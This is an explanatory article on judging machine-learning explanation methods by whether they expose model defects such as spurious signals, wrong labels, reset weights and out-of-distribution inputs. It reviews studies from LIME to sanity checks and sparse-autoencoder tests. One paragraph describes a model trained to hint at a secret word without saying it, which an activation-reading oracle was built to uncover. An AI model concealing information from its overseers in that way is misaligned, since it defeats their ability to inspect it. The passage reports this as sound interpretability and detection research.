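# Judging explanation methods by the model defects they reveal

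## What developers want from an explanation

An explanation method takes a trained machine-learning model and returns an account of what drives its outputs. Developers use these methods because a trained model consists of thousands to billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why the model called one photograph a wolf and another a dog. A customer may want an explanation for reassurance, and a regulator may want one to assess risk. Developers have a more practical use for explanations, which is finding defects. A defect is a fault in the data, the model or the input that makes the model wrong, or right for the wrong reason. Explanation methods can therefore be judged by whether a developer who has the explanation finds the defect.

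Developers usually check a model by measuring its accuracy on held-out data, which are examples kept back from training. These normally come from the same collection as the training examples, so they share its quirks. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It got 94% of the held-out posts right, but only 57.3% of web pages about the same two subjects, where guessing would give about 50%. The word "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were atheism posts. Such a word is a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. When the researchers removed many such features and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the held-out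 posts and rose to 69.0% on the web pages. A developer choosing by held-out accuracy would therefore have picked the original classifier, even though it did worse on the web pages.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a bad model, a simple classifier, on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. Researchers call this a planted defect because they put it into the model themselves, so that they know what a correct explanation should reveal.

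The explanations came from LIME, the method that the paper introduced. To explain one prediction, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies of the picture with random patches greyed out, runs each copy through the classifier and records the probability of "wolf". Then it fits a simple weighted sum to those records, choosing the weights $w$ that minimise

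$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the classifier's output for an altered copy $z$, $z'$ lists the patches that the copy keeps, and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. A cap on the number of non-zero weights keeps the result short enough to read. The patches with the largest positive weights are the explanation, and for a husky that the classifier had called a wolf, they showed snow.

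The researchers then tried this on 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. The students first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labeled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing the same pictures with LIME's explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow or background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

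That is a large change, but every student answered twice, so part of it may come from a second look at the same ten pictures. All of them also judged a bad model, so the study cannot show whether explanations help people distrust bad models or make them distrust models in general. Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, advise against measuring trust, except in long-running studies that follow a whole system in real use. They recommend giving people a task, withholding the explanation from a randomly chosen group, and comparing how well the two groups do. By that reasoning, the count for snow is the more informative result, because it measures how many students found the fault.

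### The Clever Hans effect

Three years later, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reported a natural defect, one that arose in ordinary training. The classifier had learned from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and it recognised horses well. The researchers explained its answers with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the model and divides it among the pixels, so that the pixel scores add up to the output. For some horse pictures, a heat map of these scores highlighted a tag in the lower left corner that gave the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag. When the researchers cut it out, the classifier's "horse" output weakened markedly, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the answer changed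 from "car" to "horse".

The name "Clever Hans" comes from a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was in fact responding to slight facial expressions in his questioners, and could not answer when he could not see a face. Machine-learning researchers now use the name for any model that relies on a spurious signal. Lapuschkin and colleagues put "unmasking" such models in their title, and the Ferrari classified as a horse made it easy to believe that heat maps would expose them.

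Their own results support a narrower belief, that heat maps can raise suspicions which then need testing. A neural network in the same study recognised aeroplanes partly from the padding at the picture's edges, which developers add because the network accepts only square images. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye, and found it only with a program that grouped the heat maps by similarity. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on debugging, relays the criticism that heat maps often serve as descriptions, without making a claim that a test could refute. With the horses, the heat map led the researchers to suspect that the network relied on the tag, which they could test, and cutting and pasting the tag confirmed it.

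### The families of explanation

Both these early studies relied on feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. It works on text and records as well as pictures. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model diagnoses flu, and the scores show "sneeze" and "headache" counting towards the diagnosis and "no fatigue" counting against it.

Concept scores replace pixels with ideas that people have words for. The best-known version, TCAV, comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To ask whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and records the activations that each picture produces: the numbers that the network computes at an intermediate layer. A linear classifier that separates the two sets supplies a direction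 $v$ that stands for "striped". For each zebra picture $x$, the analyst computes

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

where $f(x)$ is the picture's activations and $h$ is the network's "zebra" output as a function of them. A positive value means that a small step towards "striped" raises the output, and the concept score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive value. Any random set of pictures also yields some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, and discarded concepts whose scores did not differ reliably from one half. Stripes passed for zebras. The concept "female" scored high for the class "apron", which is a sign of hidden bias: reliance on a spurious signal or a protected trait that ordinary accuracy figures do not show.

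Developers can trace a prediction back to the data by ranking training examples by their influence on it. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, a 2020 paper on language models, uses a technique from Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The technique estimates how the learned weights would shift if one training example counted slightly more, and how that shift would affect a particular prediction. Removing an example with a positive score would lower the model's confidence in the prediction, and removing one with a negative score would raise it. If a classifier calls a friendly film review hostile, and the top-ranked example is another friendly review labelled "hostile", the developer has probably found a labelling error.

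A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. If a bank's model refuses a loan, for example, the explanation might be that it would have approved the same application with a higher income. If a new postcode alone would have been enough, the developer has a bias to investigate. Counterfactuals are a black-box tool, like LIME, because they need only a model's inputs and outputs. Concept scores require access to the network's internals, which makes them a white-box tool.

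A newer family of white-box methods, built for language models, reads internal activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. In one test, the model under study had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "tree", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of trials, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. Such scores need careful interpretation because an oracle can sometimes reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out.

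Finally, a language model can explain its own answer, either by writing a justification alongside it or by writing out its reasoning step by step beforehand. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives an example from fact-checking. Given a claim about the Rodney King riots and the most populous county in the USA, a model can justify its verdict by pointing to evidence that mentions Los Angeles County. Such explanations are the easiest kind to read, but a model can produce a fluent justification that has little to do with how it reached the answer.

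### Faithful, plausible, useful

That risk shows why three questions need separate answers: whether the explanation is faithful, meaning it matches what drives the model's output; whether it is plausible, meaning people find it convincing; and whether it helps someone find a fault.

An invented case pulls them apart. A packing plant trains a classifier to pick out bruised apples. In the training photographs most of the bruised apples happened to lie on trays with a blue rim, and the classifier relies on the rim. Its developer tries three explanation methods:

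- A table gives the exact contribution of each of a million pixels. It is faithful, but nobody can read it, so it persuades no one and the developer learns nothing.
- A neat heat map centres on the brown spot, because the method's makers tuned it to match outlines drawn by fruit inspectors. Everyone finds it plausible. It is also wrong, and the fault stays in place.
- A faulty program returns a blank map whenever a picture contains much blue. A blank map implies that no pixel mattered, which is false, and it convinces nobody. But the developer wonders why some maps are blank, lays those pictures side by side and sees the rim.

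In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with these highlights, even though they have no connection to the model's reasoning. That usefulness is luck, so a developer cannot count on the system to help with the next defect. When a faithful method helps with one defect, the developer has at least a reason to expect it to help with others.

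But faithfulness is hard to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge it, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting the parts of the input with the highest scores and checking whether the output changes. These tests can disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) attributes this to the word "faithfulness", which does not specify exactly how an explanation should correspond to a model's behaviour, so each test is based on a different interpretation. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against a yes-or-no verdict. Because an explanation simplifies the model, it will always be unfaithful somewhere, so they would ask whether it is faithful enough for the job.

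Experiments confirm that an explanation can have one of these qualities and lack another. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted spurious signals, such as a coloured square in the corner. They then trained classifiers to produce heat maps that stayed on the garment. Agreement between the maps and the garments' outlines rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on pictures where the planted signals no longer predicted the label rose by at most 1.6 points. Sun reports that highlighted words that did well on faithfulness tests were not necessarily good indicators of whether a language model had used the text it was given.

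Kim and colleagues tested whether explanations help people, using 50 online workers. They trained image classifiers on pictures with captions written into them, then tested each classifier on pictures without captions to see whether it relied more on the image or the caption. The workers tried to judge from heat maps which one each classifier relied on more. They were right 52% of the time, where chance was 50%, and workers who were wrong were about as likely to feel very confident as workers who were right.

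### What a model's designer needs to see

How much each quality matters depends on who is using the explanation. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) reviewed 226 papers and sorted the goals of explanation by user. Novices, who use AI products without knowing how they work, need to understand roughly how the system works, judge how far to rely on it, notice unfair treatment and learn which of their personal data it uses. Data experts, such as doctors and security analysts, need to inspect models and to tune or select them. Model designers need to interpret what a model has learned and to debug it. The survey also lists other uses for designers, such as detecting biased datasets, detecting adversarial attacks and predicting failures.

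Patients and engineers can need very different explanations of the same tumour detector. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (Gomes, Natraj and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a patient might want to see the detector's labels next to a human expert's, while an engineer might want heat maps from each layer of the network. The comparison succeeds if it gives the patient justified confidence in the detector. It would not help an engineer whose detector relied on a scanner's markings. That engineer needs an explanation that reveals this reliance and so lowers confidence in the results that depend on it.

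Developers particularly need explanations to expose hidden biases, input flaws and edge cases. Hidden biases include the reliance on snow or on the source tag. Input flaws are faults in the data that a model learns from or receives, such as a wrong label, a corrupted field or an input unlike anything in the training set. Edge cases are rare or unusual inputs on which a model may fail even though its average performance is good. Adversaries create some of these inputs. For example, Kim and colleagues altered an image of near-random noise until a network classified it as a zebra, though the image's concept scores still differed from those of real zebras.

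An explanation method that exposes one of these defects may not help with another. It has to bring out a pattern across many predictions to reveal a hidden bias, but lead the developer to a particular record to reveal an input flaw. Edge cases are even harder to find because the developer may not have an input that exposes them. A heat map of one husky image cannot reveal a wrong label elsewhere in the training set. A ranking of training examples might, but for the husky it could well return images of wolves in snow, and the developer would still have to notice what they had in common.

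## Planting a known defect to test explanations

Nobody knows the true reasons behind an ordinary model's answers, so nobody can check an explanation against them. When a heat map for a husky highlights the snow, a reader can't tell from the map alone whether the model relies on snow or the method produced a bad map. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a defect. They train a model to have a particular fault, confirm the fault with a separate check, and then see whether the explanation shows it. The separate check is essential because the training may not produce the intended fault. A network trained on wolves in snow might still learn to recognise the wolves themselves, and a heat map that ignored the snow would then be correct.

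Ribeiro and colleagues planted one defect and tested one explanation method. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested about fifteen feature attribution methods on four defects in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), then asked people to judge models using the attribution maps. The paper covers only image classifiers and is old for the field, but it set the pattern for this kind of test.

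### Three sources of defects

Training a classifier means choosing weights $\theta$ that minimise a loss $L$, which measures how badly the classifier's outputs fit the labels $Y$ of the training inputs $X$. The trained classifier $f_\theta$ then takes a new input $x$. Adebayo and colleagues sort defects by which of these components is faulty.

| Source | Defect tested | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
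| Training data | Spurious signal in the inputs | $\arg\min_\theta L(X_{\text{spurious}}, Y_{\text{train}}; \theta)$ |
| Training data | Wrong labels | $\arg\min_\theta L(X_{\text{train}}, Y_{\text{wrong}}; \theta)$ |
| Model | Weights reset to random values | $f_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(x_{\text{test}})$ |
| Test input | Input from another distribution | $f_\theta(x_{\text{OOD}})$ |

$\arg\min_\theta L$ means the weights that give the smallest loss. With a spurious signal or wrong labels, the training procedure correctly minimizes the loss, but on flawed data. Reset weights are a fault that a coding error could cause. "Out of distribution" (OOD) means that the input is unlike the training data.

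The published NeurIPS reviews of *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) include an objection to this scheme. Many models first train on a large unlabelled dataset, and the table has no category for a badly chosen one. It is also unclear whether an adversarial input exposes a fault in the data or in the model. The objection is fair when the scheme is used to diagnose a real system, but it matters less for a planted defect, because the researchers know its source.

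### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

To plant the spurious signal, the researchers built a small network to tell birds from dogs, using about 10,000 pictures. Trained normally, it reached 94% accuracy on test pictures. They then pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, and trained the network again. To check that it had learned to use the backgrounds, they showed it skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them. It labeled the skies as birds and the bamboo forests as dogs 97% of the time.

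The network could therefore answer from the background alone, though it may still have used the animal when one was present. A direct test would be to show it birds in front of bamboo and see whether its answer followed the animal or the background.

The researchers made heat maps with fifteen methods. The simplest is the gradient, which scores each pixel by how much a tiny change in it would change the output. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the picture, and VarGrad takes their variance instead. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. The fifteen also included LIME and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation.

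To score a map, the researchers compared it with a mask, a picture of what the map ought to look like. The measure was the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares two pictures $A$ and $B$ one small patch at a time:

$$\text{SSIM}(A, B) = \frac{k + 2ab}{k + a^2 + b^2} \times \frac{m + 2\sigma_{AB}}{m + v_A + v_B}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the average brightness of the two patches, $v_A$ and $v_B$ are their variances, and $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, which is high when both patches are light and dark in the same places. The constants $k$ and $m$ are small. Identical pictures score 1, and pictures with unrelated patterns score close to 0. Random noise scored about 0.000003 against the real maps. There is no agreed score at which two maps count as the same, and one NeurIPS reviewer called the measure ad hoc.

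Adebayo and colleagues scored the methods against two masks. The strict mask gives full weight to the whole background and none to the animal. Against it, thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but VarGrad scored 0.075 and a squared version of SmoothGrad scored 0.063. For the relaxed mask, they took each method's own map of the background without an animal and blanked out the area where the animal would be. Against this mask, every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and VarGrad scored highest.

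The verdict on VarGrad therefore depends on the mask. The strict mask assumes that the network uses every part of the background equally. If the network uses only a few bamboo stems, a faithful map will mark those stems and score badly. The relaxed mask allows for this, but it compares a method with itself. A program that only traced edges, without using the network at all, would mark the same stems with or without the dog, so it would match the relaxed mask everywhere outside the dog. SSIM also rates two nearly blank patches as nearly identical, because the constants in its formula then outweigh the other terms. This gives an advantage to methods whose maps are mostly dark. It may partly explain VarGrad's success, since VarGrad also had the highest similarity scores in a later test where high similarity was a bad sign.

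Together, the two masks support the conclusion that most of the methods gave the background substantial weight when the network relied on it, but they are not enough to rank the methods.

All the pictures in this test contained the spurious background, which made the defect easier to find. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers added a red square to the corner of training pictures of sheep, but not to the test pictures. The network learned to rely on the square and often misclassified sheep without it as cows. A heat map of a misclassified test picture could not mark the square, because the picture didn't contain it. The researchers found the square by tracing the error to the most influential training picture and scoring that picture's pixels instead.

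### Wrong labels, reset weights and foreign inputs

To test whether explanations reveal wrong labels, Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training pictures of birds and dogs. They then compared two explanation maps of a mislabelled picture, one from the network that had learned the wrong label and one from a network that had learned the right one. For every method, the two maps had a structural similarity (SSIM) between 0.73 and 0.99. A developer who saw only the map would have little chance of telling that the label was wrong.

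Part of this similarity may come from the network rather than the maps. Its accuracy on the training set was about 93%, so it probably never fitted some of the wrong labels, and in those cases a faithful map need not have changed. The researchers may also have used the maps to explain the wrong quantity. A NeurIPS reviewer suggested explaining the loss on a misclassified picture instead of the output, because the loss depends on the label. In a small trial, the researchers had more success with influence functions, which rank training examples and so suit this defect better.

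The test of reset weights used VGG-16, a network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. The researchers reset its weights to random values one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output, and compared each new map with the original. Several methods gave almost the same map even after the upper layers had lost what they had learned. These methods all alter the backward pass to keep mainly positive contributions. Guided backpropagation, for instance, sets negative gradients to zero, which gives crisp and attractive maps. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation failed in the same way. Lapuschkin and colleagues had used that family of methods to find the source tag on the horse pictures, so a method that helps reveal one defect can miss another.

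To test inputs from another distribution, the researchers made maps of small pictures of clothing with VGG-16 and three other networks, one trained on clothing, one on handwritten digits, and one on birds and dogs. The maps often looked alike. For the plain gradient, the SSIM between the clothing network's map and the digit network's was 0.70, but the correlation between their rankings of pixels by score was 0.001. Both maps showed the outline of a shirt, but the pixels that mattered most in one were unrelated to those in the other. Somebody looking at the digit network's map would see a shirt and might think that the network understood the picture.

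### From a marked background to a rejected model

The researchers then tested whether people could use the maps. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience of machine learning. Each played the role of a quality tester at a company that sold dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the model's answers and heat maps, rated whether the model was ready for sale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason for their rating.

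One model was healthy. The others had a planted defect: reliance on the background, training on random labels, a reset top layer, or test pictures of breeds that the model had never learned. Participants firmly rejected the models with random labels, a reset layer or unfamiliar breeds, but they mostly cited the models' wrong answers as their reason and seldom mentioned the maps. This is unsurprising, because all of the random-label model's training labels were random, compared with 10% in the earlier test, so its answers were absurd. Participants could also give only one reason, as a NeurIPS reviewer noticed, so anyone who used both the answer and the map had to choose between them. The reviewer suggested asking only about pictures that the model got right.

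The model that relied on backgrounds comes close to that. The researchers had given each breed its own scene in training, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees, and they used the same scenes in the test pictures. Its answers therefore gave little away, and the map mattered more. These were the average ratings:

| Type of map | Healthy model | Model relying on backgrounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
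| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, participants clearly preferred the healthy model, though some still recommended the defective one. With integrated gradients, they rated the defective model slightly higher than the healthy one.

It is tempting to reason that if the map marks the background, a developer will reject the model. That inference has several steps:

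1. The network relies on the background.
2. The map marks the background.
3. The developer notices that the map marks the background and not the dog.
4. The developer concludes that something is wrong with the network.
5. The developer thinks the fault serious enough to reject the model.

The test with animal-free pictures supports the claim that the network relied on the background, at least for birds and dogs, and the SSIM scores support the claim that the maps marked the background. In the user study, with every type of map, most participants said that the defective model's map had failed to highlight the part of the picture they expected. Yet they did not reject this model as firmly as the others, so the weak step is concluding from an odd map that the network is at fault. Participants could have blamed the map instead, which would have been reasonable with integrated gradients, since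 even the healthy model got a poor rating with that method.

The evidence on noticing is also somewhat uncertain. "Not where I expected" could describe a map that clearly marked a canyon or one that looked like scattered dots. The study also had no group without maps, and some participants may have become suspicious simply because all the beagles were standing in a canyon. The ratings therefore show how well people did with each type of map, but not the uplift, which is the gain over the same people working without a map.

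Adebayo and colleagues caution that most people can recognise a beagle, so wrong answers were easy to spot. Testers of a model for an unfamiliar task could not rely on the answers in this way and might pay more attention to the maps, but they would also know less about what the maps should show. Even the dog testers had an advantage over most developers, who do not know in advance which defect to look for.

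### Networks that have learned nothing

The idea of resetting the weights comes from an earlier paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, in which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that everything a network has learned is in its weights. If a method gives the same map before and after the weights are scrambled, the map cannot describe what the network learned and is no use for debugging it.

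"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the weights of an ImageNet network in 17 steps, starting at the output layer. The maps from the plain gradient changed, and so did those from Grad-CAM, which scores broad regions of the picture using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation gave the same map throughout. Integrated gradients was harder to judge because the outline of a bird stayed visible after several steps, even though the correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero almost at once. The outline remains because the method multiplies an averaged gradient by the picture, and a picture multiplied by random numbers still looks much like the picture.

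In a companion test, the researchers shuffled all the training labels and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new pictures, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures strikingly like some of the heat maps. This result weakened the case for the habit of choosing methods by how sensible their maps looked.

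Later work showed that the test's result can depend on the images used. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a typical ImageNet photograph has one object in the middle. Even a random network responds mostly to that object, so correct maps of the random and trained networks could look the same. Yona and Greenfeld made pictures that joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the espresso. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one because it marked both halves for the random network and only the espresso for the trained one.

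Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test's scoring can reward noise. The test favors a low SSIM between the old and new maps, and SSIM is close to zero when their covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ is zero. A method that returned random noise would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps to explain why they do well on the test. Scrambling the upper layers also leaves some of the model's behavior intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the grass in a picture, no upper layer can, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank before and after scrambling. When the researchers covered up parts of pictures and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation predicted the effect better than the plain gradient did.

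A map that stays the same after a complete reset is suspect, and a developer should try the method on a task like the espresso and the baboon before relying on it. But the amount a map changes doesn't measure how good it is. The SSIM scores for wrong labels and foreign inputs need the same caution, since two maps can be alike because the networks really do respond to the same things.

### Dead salmon

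The problem also affects methods other than heat maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. It had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to show a response by chance.

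Researchers ran 300 film reviews through a version of the language model BERT with random weights. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the network's activations whether each review was favourable. The probe did better than chance, although the network had learned nothing.

Similar results exist for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that rewrites a language model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a long list. Ideally, each feature stands for one idea. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe the features and scored how well each description predicted where its feature was active. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. The random networks' features tended to respond to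 a single word or word fragment, so their descriptions were accurate but described the text rather than anything the network had learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) made the autoencoder partly random instead. It scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for a fully trained one, and 0.73 against 0.72 when they used the features to edit the model's behaviour. When they planted known features in artificial data, three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of them, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data.

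Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, which needs a stated target, a margin of error and a comparison with chance. To state the target, a researcher specifies the questions that the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure of error. The best explanation $e$ is then the one with the smallest expected error,

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\bigl[D(q(f), S_e(q))\bigr]$$

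where $\mu$ is the mix of questions, $q(f)$ is the true answer to question $q$ about the network $f$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation predicts, and $D$ is the error between them.

Sometimes several explanations fit equally well. For example, a network might copy its input, 0 or 1, into two internal units, A and B, and output 1 if either of them is 1. "The network works through A" predicts every output, and so does "the network works through B". The two explanations are also equally simple, so choosing between them takes more tests. If a researcher forces A to 1, the output becomes 1 whatever the input, which the explanation that mentions only B cannot predict. Until someone runs that experiment, a report should say only that either unit would be enough to produce the outputs.

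For the comparison with chance, the researchers apply the same method to $B$ random versions of the network and compute

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

where $T$ measures how well the explanation fits the real network, $T_b$ measures the fit for random version $b$, and $\#$ counts the random versions that fit at least as well. Twenty versions are enough for a $\hat{p}$ below 0.05. This avoids the flaw that Binder and colleagues found, because $T$ measures how well an explanation fits and not how much it changes. Pure noise would fit the trained network no better than the random ones, and so would fail.

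The test overturned a standard finding when researchers compared trained BERT with 100 random versions of it. Probes for favourable reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained network, but at no layer were they statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. Probes for parts of speech did distinguishably better on the trained network only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the words themselves and is preserved by random layers, so the trained network adds only the difference between its results and the random networks' results.

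The researchers call this a very low bar, and an explanation that clears it may still be wrong. It also applies when explanations are judged by the defects they reveal, because, as Méloux and colleagues observe, a test of usefulness can produce dead salmon too. A method that marked the background of every picture would do very well on the birds and dogs. Comparing it with random noise would not expose the problem, since almost any map with some structure can beat noise. A better comparison would be a network trained on birds and dogs with mixed backgrounds and shown the same pictures. If the method marked the bamboo just as strongly for that network, those marks would be false alarms. The dog-breed study did include a healthy model, and without its rating of 2.81 nobody could tell that participants given integrated gradients were failing to separate the good model from the bad one.

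## Biases the developer does not already suspect

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations would help an engineer discover a fault she does not suspect. In its example, she receives a network trained to detect arthritis in knee X-rays, and a hospital is about to start using it. She does not know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the images.

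The researchers knew which signal they had planted in their earlier tests with birds and dogs, and they scored each heat map by how well it marked that signal. Such a test shows whether an explanation can confirm a bias that someone already suspects. But an engineer who suspected the tag would hardly need an explanation, because she could paste the tag onto other X-rays and see whether the network's answers changed. Explanations would be most valuable for biases she had not thought of.

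Adebayo's doctoral thesis, *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (2022), which includes the same experiments, describes two ways for the developer to proceed. She can list possible signals and test the network for each one, which works only if the tag is on her list and the explanation method doesn't raise false alarms about the other signals. Or she can look through explanations of ordinary X-rays and hope that something looks wrong.

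### Making sure that the model is faulty

The researchers planted signals in three sets of images: hand X-rays, which a network sorts into five age groups; knee X-rays, which it grades for arthritis from 0 to 4; and photographs of ten dog breeds. The signals were a tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. They paired each signal with a single class. For example, every hand X-ray from the pre-puberty group carried the tag, and no other hand X-ray did.

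To confirm that a network had learned to rely on a signal, the researchers defined a *spurious score*. For a model $f$, a signal $c$ and the class $j$ that goes with it, the score is

$$\text{SC}_{c,j}(f) = P\bigl[f(x^{+c}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr]$$

where $x$ is a picture without the signal and $x^{+c}$ is the same picture with the signal added. In other words, the researchers take the pictures that the model does not already put in class $j$, add the signal, and count the share that move to class $j$.

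Suppose the knee network receives 250 X-rays without tags and assigns 50 of them to grade 2, the grade whose training pictures carried the tag. Those 50 don't count because they are already in grade 2. Someone pastes the tag onto the other 200, and 180 of them change to grade 2. The spurious score is 180/200, or 0.90.

Adebayo and colleagues called a model faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, so this invented network would qualify. They called a model sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. This check is better than the one they used in 2020, when they showed the network backgrounds with no animals in them, because the knee is still in the picture and the tag has to override it. But the tests excluded models that scored between 0.1 and 0.85, so the results cover only models that depended on a signal heavily or hardly at all, and a natural defect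 could easily fall in between.

### Three measures and what the tag did to them

The researchers defined three measures using the faulty and sound models. In the formulas below, $E_F$ and $E_S$ are explanations of the faulty and the sound model, $x$ is a plain picture, $x^{+}$ is the same picture with the signal, $g$ is an ideal explanation that marks only the signal, and $\text{sim}$ measures similarity.

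| Measure | Formula | Score of a good method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known-signal detection | $\text{sim}(E_F(x^{+}),\, g)$ | High |
| Cause for concern | $\text{sim}(E_F(x),\, E_S(x))$ | Low |
| False alarm | $\text{sim}(E_S(x^{+}),\, E_F(x^{+}))$ | Low |

Known-signal detection applies when a developer already suspects the tag and examines a picture that has one. The cause-for-concern measure applies when a developer sees only plain pictures. If the faulty model's explanations of those pictures look just like a sound model's, she can't detect the fault from them. A high false-alarm score means that the sound model's explanation of a tagged picture resembles the faulty model's, so a developer might reject a model that ignores the tag.

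For heat maps, the researchers again measured similarity with SSIM. As a rule of thumb, they treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They tested four methods with the tag:

| Pictures | Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bone age | Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
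| | Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| | False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Knee | Known signal | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| | Cause for concern | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| | False alarm | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Dogs | Known signal | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| | Cause for concern | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| | False alarm | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Guided backpropagation was best at marking a known tag, even though it had failed the tests with scrambled weights. But it scored worst on the other two measures, because its maps of faulty and sound models looked very similar.

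The known-signal scores are less impressive when compared with the scores for sound models. The researchers also measured how closely a sound model's map of a tagged picture matched the ideal map $g$, although a sound model has no reason to give the tag any weight. These scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. On the dog pictures, the gradient map scored higher for the sound model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71), and no method gave the faulty model an advantage of more than 0.07. The largest advantage for a faulty model was 0.21, with integrated gradients on bone age.

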